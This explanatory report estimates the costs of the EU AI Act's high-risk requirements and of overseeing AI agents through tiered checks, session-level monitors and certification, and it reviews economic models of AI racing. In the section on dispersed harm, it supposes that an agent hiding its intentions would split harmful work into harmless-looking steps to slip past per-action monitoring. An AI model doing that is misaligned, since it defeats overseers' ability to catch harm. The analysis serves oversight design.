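The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and have a quality management system, among other things. Two figures for the cost of compliance have circulated for years: 17% of AI spending and €400,000 for a small business.

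The European Commission ordered the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). According to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, the study estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. That implies an investment of about €176,000 per product. The 17% applies to a high-risk product from a company that doesn't already do any of the required work.

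In July 2021, Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, turned this into a cost for the whole economy. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry US think tank ITIF. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of all AI investment. If so, the calculation assumed about €182 billion of investment over five years:

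€182 billion × 17% ≈ €31 billion

CEPS had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduces the total to about €3.1 billion. Excluding work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that a system is accurate, reduces it further.

The €400,000 appears to be the cost of a quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspected that the Center had added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. Most of that is a one-time cost, and it covers the whole company however many products it sells.

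A particular company's overhead can be much higher or lower than 17%. The table spreads the cost of a new quality management system over five years and uses the €176,000 product as the baseline. The last two rows may be somewhat too high because the table doesn't account for any overlap between the two kinds of cost.

| Company | Yearly overhead per high-risk product |
|---|---|
| Already does everything the Act requires | Close to 0% |
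| Has a quality management system but does none of the other work | 17% |
| Has neither, and sells ten high-risk products | 23–25% |
| Has neither, and sells one high-risk product | 80–95% |

Mueller was therefore right that the Act could be very expensive for a small company starting from nothing, even though €31 billion was a bad estimate for the economy. Four years later, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeated the 17% and €400,000 figures. It correctly described the 17% as a maximum for affected systems, but one of its two references for the €400,000 is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which predates the AI Act and can't be the source.

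### Who would pay, and how often

Much of the dispute is about how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15%, which would mean a total cost of €1.6 to €4.6 billion over five years using Mueller's investment figure. Mueller counted whole sectors, such as health, education and finance, and so put 35% of the economy by value in the high-risk category. CEPS objected that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not timetabling software. CEPS was right about how the law works, but it assumed its 10% figure rather than counting systems. Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, challenged that figure from within the European Parliament and asked for a new assessment.

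The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality management system. According to WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they left this cost out because most AI companies already had such a system, so including it would be "misleading". That is reasonable for a medical device maker, which needs one anyway, but less so for a software start-up whose first product screens job applicants.

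The Commission's estimates were lower than the study's. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives one-off costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of 5 to 8% of the €176,000 product. It also gives a recurring cost of €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which could exceed the one-off costs after two or three years. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, gave the version it examined a negative opinion.

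Companies can also spend money to stay out of the high-risk category. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might add a person who nominally makes the final decision, then argue that the system isn't autonomous and falls outside the Act. If that person approves nearly everything, as many users of coding agents do, the firm has paid for a reviewer and gained little safety.

Even the full 17% is small compared with the cost of conventional certification, which at the more demanding levels can raise a disciplined team's development costs several-fold. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but it doesn't require evidence of a failure rate like those in the SIL table. The 17% is therefore of little use for estimating the cost of bringing an AI agent up to a high integrity level.

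### A moving timetable and few observed costs

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards, most of them due at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. A company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one standard, so even one published in January 2026 would have left barely enough time.

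In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the text, which the Council of the EU published, the Commission acknowledged that a lack of standards and assessment bodies had made compliance more expensive. In March 2026 industry groups were still pressing for further changes.

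The delay also postpones any good evidence about costs. The figures from Renda and colleagues, Mueller and the Commission are all forecasts from 2021, before the Act was final. Writing on behalf of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) gave the same total as Mueller in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but that is an industry claim, not a record of spending. The most useful evidence would be accounts from companies that have taken a high-risk system through the whole process, with the work they were already doing listed separately.

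## An estimate of oversight costs for AI agents and their effect on adoption

No company seems to have published the full cost of overseeing its AI agents, so this estimate combines figures from different products and fills the gaps with guesses. We call an input measured if it comes from agents in real use, borrowed if it comes from some other system, and assumed if it is a guess. Unless stated otherwise, we compare costs to the computing cost of running the same agent with no checks.

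### Average overhead when checks differ by risk

Suppose a company sorts an agent's actions into tiers by risk and gives each tier a different check. The running overhead is then a weighted average:

average overhead = sum over all tiers of (share of actions × extra cost per action)

| Check | Extra cost per action | Basis for the extra cost | Share of actions, good sorting | Adds to overhead | Share of actions, poor sorting | Adds to overhead |
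|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1% | Borrowed from Anthropic's chat classifiers | 94% | 0.9% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 30% | Assumed | 5% | 1.5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Heavy | 900% | Assumed | 1% | 9% | 5% | 45% |
| **Total** | | | | **About 11%** | | **About 47%** |

The heavy check makes an action ten times as expensive, so applying it to every action would create a 900% overhead. With good sorting, the overhead is about 11%. If the company has trouble recognising dangerous actions and sends 5% of all actions to the heavy check to be safe, the overhead rises to about 47%.

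The shares in the table are assumptions, but measurements from real agents are close to those in the good-sorting column. In OpenAI's internal snapshot of its coding agent, 7.2% of actions left the sandbox and needed a review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every irreversible action gets the heavy check and the rest of the 7.2% get the medium one, the overhead is about 10%.

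That calculation mixes two companies' agents, and irreversibility is only a rough guide to danger. An email to a customer can't be unsent but is usually harmless, while an agent that switches off a payment system for an hour can do a lot of damage even though someone can switch it back on. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the actions and couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

The 900% figure is a guess, though a quick human approval could easily cost that much. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At $50 an hour, eight seconds costs 11 cents, about nine times the cost of an action that uses 1.2 cents of computing.

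The heavy check accounts for almost four-fifths of the 11% overhead. Sending another 1% of all actions to it adds about 9 percentage points, whereas making the light check free would save less than one. A company can therefore reduce its overhead most by improving how it sorts actions or finding a cheaper heavy check.

The estimate should also weight each share of actions by how much computing those actions use. If the 1% of actions that get the heavy check each use three times as much computing as the others, the overhead is about 29% instead of 11%.

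### The case for a concentrated tax

A safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost if one action in a thousand needs it. A common objection to expensive safeguards is that a company that pays for them will lose business to one that doesn't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that this assumes the company pays the extra cost on every action.

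Gooen suggests two ways to limit how much work needs expensive oversight. A company can learn which tasks are critical, such as migrating a large corporate database. It can also redesign the work so that the critical steps are few and separate from the rest. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests.

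Some products let customers concentrate the cost in this way. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that uses a team of agents to review a pull request for $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic puts the average cost of its coding agent at about $13 per developer per active day. Assuming a developer opens one pull request a day, a $20 review of each one adds about 150% to that cost, while reviewing one in 20 adds about 8%.

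Administrators can switch the service on only for chosen projects, and Anthropic also offers a manual setting that lets developers request a review of a particular pull request. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* similarly recommends saving money on ordinary work by having a cheaper model do most of a task and call a stronger one at key moments.

Anthropic spreads the cost of agent review across nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, which suggests that a lighter process was missing problems or weak points in many changes, including some that looked routine. In one case, the agents found that a one-line change would have stopped users from logging in to a service.

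A reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* objected that AI companies already run classifiers on every prompt, and asked how the "top" tasks were ranked. The reply was that existing classifiers mostly refuse openly dangerous requests, such as instructions for a bomb, while the expensive agents would be for tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences. Sorting tasks this way is harder because a request to update a production database contains nothing suspicious, so the company has to know what the database is for.

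### When danger is hidden or spread out

Concentrating the alignment tax in heavy checks on some actions works only if those actions carry most of the danger. Gooen accepts that risk could be spread too widely across tasks for this to work, but doesn't expect that.

Whether tiered checks prevent more harm than a uniform check depends on how much of the expected harm comes from the actions that get the heavy check. Suppose the heavy check prevents 99% of the harm from those actions and the lighter checks prevent none. The alternative is a medium check on every action, which costs 30% and prevents 80% of all harm. If 95% of the expected harm comes from the heavily checked actions, the tiered system prevents 94% of all harm at about a third of the cost of the medium check. If only half of the harm comes from those actions, the tiered system prevents about 50%. The two systems prevent the same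 amount of harm when the heavily checked actions account for about 81% of it.

Nobody has measured this figure for real agents, and it could vary a lot. Claude Code's permission check handled plainly dangerous commands much better than limits the user had never stated, and a sorting system would probably have the same weakness.

Harm can also build up over many harmless-looking steps. An agent might read a customer list, copy part of it into a report, and later send the report to an outside contractor, each of which could be normal office work. Anthropic's 0.8% figure can't reflect this danger because Anthropic could examine its customers' agents only one action at a time. An agent deliberately hiding its intentions would have a reason to split its work into such steps.

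Running totals solve part of this problem. A daily spending limit stops 100 small payments as well as it stops one large one, and it costs almost nothing to check. For harms that are harder to count, a second model could read the record of the whole session. Assuming this added 5% to the cost of every session, the overhead in the example would rise from 11% to about 16%, which seems reasonable if much of the danger is spread across many small actions.

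Human oversight doesn't currently fill this gap. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and suggested that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. However, experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them seem to be watching the work as a whole.

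### Certification, delay and the next release

The running overhead leaves out costs that a company pays once for each model. Spreading them over the agent's runs gives:

one-off cost per run = (certification + value of delay) ÷ runs before the next release

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The table compares that measured volume with 1,000 runs a day at a company.

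The other inputs are assumptions. Certification costs $5 million, roughly the price of 60,000 lines of flight software at the Brazilian project's rate. It delays the new model by 30 days, and the new model is worth 50 cents more per run than the old one.

| Cost per run | 100,000 runs a day | 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Certification, model in use for 180 days | $0.28 | $27.78 |
| Certification, model in use for 60 days | $0.83 | $83.33 |
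| Delay, model in use for 180 days | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Delay, model in use for 60 days | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Certification costs the smaller company 100 times as much per run as the larger one. Delay costs both companies the same amount per run, because a company's losses while it waits grow in proportion to its number of runs. Frequent releases raise the costs of both certification and delay.

A small company could avoid most of this cost by buying an agent that a large supplier has already certified. It could also certify a simple guard outside the model, such as a payment limit, and keep it when the model changes. If the guard also costs $5 million to certify but lasts five years, it costs the smaller company $2.74 per run.

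These figures apply only to agents at roughly today's level of ability. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) proposes treating the safety tax as a function of a technology's capability. One curve can then describe either a one-off solution or a permanent tax. If the tax rises steeply at some level of capability, an average from earlier models would badly underestimate the tax for later ones.

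Human review also delays individual pieces of work. In a sample of 120 pull requests from July and August 2026, Amplifying found a median time to acceptance of about 8 minutes without human review and 4.1 hours with it. People may have chosen to review the larger or harder changes, so review may not explain the whole difference. If it did, reviewing 1% of changes would add about 2.4 minutes per change on average, and reviewing all of them would add about four hours.

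### When will a company pay?

A deployer, the company that puts an agent to work, has a selfish reason to adopt a safeguard when, for each run:

running cost + one-off cost < share of the loss it would bear × expected loss avoided + other gains

The expected loss that a safeguard avoids is the chance of a harmful action, multiplied by the size of the loss and the fraction of such losses the safeguard prevents. The safeguard can also save employees' time and give the deployer access to customers who insist on it. Society bears the whole loss, so a deployer that bears only part of it may reject a safeguard that is worth having for society.

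This estimate uses assumed figures for an AI agent that organises a company's internal files. Each run costs 20 cents, and one run in 1,000 causes a mistake that takes $50 of staff time to fix. An oversight check that prevents 80% of these mistakes saves an average of 4 cents a run. The company would therefore pay for the check if it added 11% to the cost of a run (about 2 cents), but not if it added 47% (about 9 cents).

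If the check also replaces one eight-second approval per run, it saves another 11 cents' worth of attention. The company would then accept even the 47% overhead. Different liability rules would not change its decision, since the company already bears the whole loss.

This matches the way automated permission checks have spread. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a check in the coding tool Cursor that interrupts about 7% of chats. Previously, some business customers had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. One figure is a share of chats and the other a share of actions, but the check clearly saves attention, and Cursor has made it the default for new users.

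A check that raises many false alarms uses up the attention it was meant to save. OpenAI's code reviewer therefore has its own version of the adoption condition for each warning:

value of a warning = chance it is right × savings − cost of verifying it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct warning saves $20, verifying any warning costs $5, and a false alarm does another $5 of damage. A warning is then worth showing only if it is more than 40% likely to be right. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their code review tool would miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because they expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy tool. Developers changed their code after about 53% of the tool's comments.

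### A high-stakes case

Suppose the smaller company's agent pays suppliers and changes the software that handles customers' money. The company gives 60% of the agent's actions the light check, 25% the medium check and 15% the heavy check, for an overhead of about 143%. If a run costs $2, the checks add $2.86. The certified guard adds another $2.74, so oversight costs $5.60 per run on top of the original $2.

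One run in 100,000 would cause a $5 million loss, and the safeguards prevent 90% of these losses. They are therefore worth $45 a run to everyone affected, eight times what they cost. Whether the company buys them depends on how much of the loss would fall on it:

| Share of the loss the company bears | Value to the company per run | Adopts at $5.60? | Adopts if customers would pay $2 more per run? |
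|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $45.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | $11.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $4.50 | No | Yes |
| 5% | $2.25 | No | No |

The company adopts the safeguards on its own only if it bears more than about 12% of the loss. A company with $500,000 in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $5 million loss, so stricter liability would not change its decision unless it also had to carry insurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives other reasons a company's share may be small. Harm may be diffuse or delayed, people may be unable to trace it to its source, and much of it may fall on people who never dealt with the company.

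Overconfidence has the same effect as limited liability. If the company would bear the full loss but believes the risk is one in a million, it values the safeguards at only $4.50 and rejects them. It would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below even one in 100,000. Boeing's mistaken hazard rating for MCAS had a similar effect. Liability may therefore need to be combined with an outside check on the company's risk estimate.

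### Why economic models of competition disagree

Economists have modeled these incentives formally and reached very different conclusions about whether competition makes AI safer. The conclusions depend mainly on who bears the loss and how much a company gains by being first.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of these accidents, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit.

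The provider may spend too little on safety because its work helps every agency, but its fees recover only part of the benefit. Fines can raise spending, though less than proportionally. In a version of the model where accidents halve each time safety data doubles, quadrupling the cost of accidents leads the agencies to collect twice as much data.

Tsoy's result is encouraging for everyday mistakes, but developers can spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits and still not spend enough. The main comparison leaves out direct harm to customers. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by contrast, developers who spend more on safety have less to spend on performance.

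Models of racing developers usually assume that one accident can ruin everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the payoffs of two players when one is about to deploy a very powerful AI system:

leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π), where V is the value of a safe system, S is the follower's share of that value, π is the chance that the system is safe and I is the leader's investment. The loss from a catastrophe, D, doesn't affect this comparison because both players lose D if the system is unsafe.

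When the investment is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 50% and the follower gets nothing, each player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds $20 billion. This holds whether a catastrophe would cost $100 billion or $100 trillion. At a cost of $100 billion, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds $120 billion. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Liability or sharing the prize could close it, but in this example the follower would have to get about 45% of the prize.

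In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last. When the danger is high, restraint can last but permanent racing can't.

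The difference arises because, in Tan's comparison, if one firm holds back, its rival deploys and the danger is the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can see what the other is doing and respond, so both can pause until safety catches up. A shared disaster deters a firm only if the firm's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, which is a reason to make developers disclose their unreleased models.

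Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each incentive contributes. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its own research creates. Together, the three would accept an extra month of delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points, 7.5 of them because it might lose the prize. When the laboratories race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend development to 69 months and reduce that chance to 6%.

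Those numbers describe a scenario in which the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the chosen speed, which partly builds in the large role of the prize. That role also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with only 39% if it is removed second.

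Gan's model is still useful for comparing an ongoing overhead with a delay. If one laboratory lost a tenth of its research computing to oversight, it would finish about 0.6 months later, and its odds against each rival would fall by about 4%. A three-month delay for certification would cut those odds by about 20%. A developer in a race might therefore accept monitoring that uses a fairly large share of its computing but strongly resist a long approval process.

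Requiring oversight from everyone removes the competitive disadvantage but doesn't necessarily slow the race. In Gan's model, when every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. Six large AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan therefore expects it to reduce some risks without slowing development.

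For most companies that use agents, Tsoy's assumptions seem more realistic than a race with one winner. An accounting firm that deploys its agent a month late loses some business but survives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that competition will lead to considerable safety investment against many kinds of accident, but that the leading AI developers will neglect research on catastrophic risks.

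### Ranges for different uses

The table applies the costs of the light, medium and heavy checks to four kinds of agent. The shares are assumptions, although the measured shares for coding agents fall within the assumed range. The last column shows the result if companies follow the adoption condition.

| Use of the agent | Low case: light / medium / heavy | High case: light / medium / heavy | Running overhead | Likely adoption |
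|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and drafting for a person who reads the result | 99.9 / 0.1 / 0% | 95 / 4.5 / 0.5% | 1–7% | Likely without a rule |
| Writing code in a sandbox | 95 / 4.8 / 0.2% | 90 / 5 / 5% | 4–47% | Likely if it saves approvals |
| Customer service with refunds and account changes | 90 / 9 / 1% | 75 / 15 / 10% | 13–95% | Likely if the company pays for mistakes |
| Payments, patient records and live infrastructure | 70 / 25 / 5% | 40 / 30 / 30% | 53–279% | Depends on liability and customers' demands |

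The ranges exclude one-off costs, which could make up most of the total for a small company with its own certified system. They also exclude agents that control dangerous machinery. Developing conventional safety software at the higher levels costs a disciplined team roughly 1.7 to 7 times as much as normal development, but nobody has certified a general-purpose model for such work, so any figure for the agent itself would be highly speculative.

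Even a large computing overhead can be a small part of the total cost. A developer who earns $50 an hour costs $400 for an eight-hour day, compared with $13 for the coding agent. A 47% overhead on the agent adds $6, or about 1.5% of the combined cost. Wasting eight minutes of the developer's time would cost slightly more. While people work alongside agents, companies should therefore care more about interruptions than about computing. Once an agent works mostly alone, computing is most of the cost, and companies will be much more tempted to cut the same 47% overhead.
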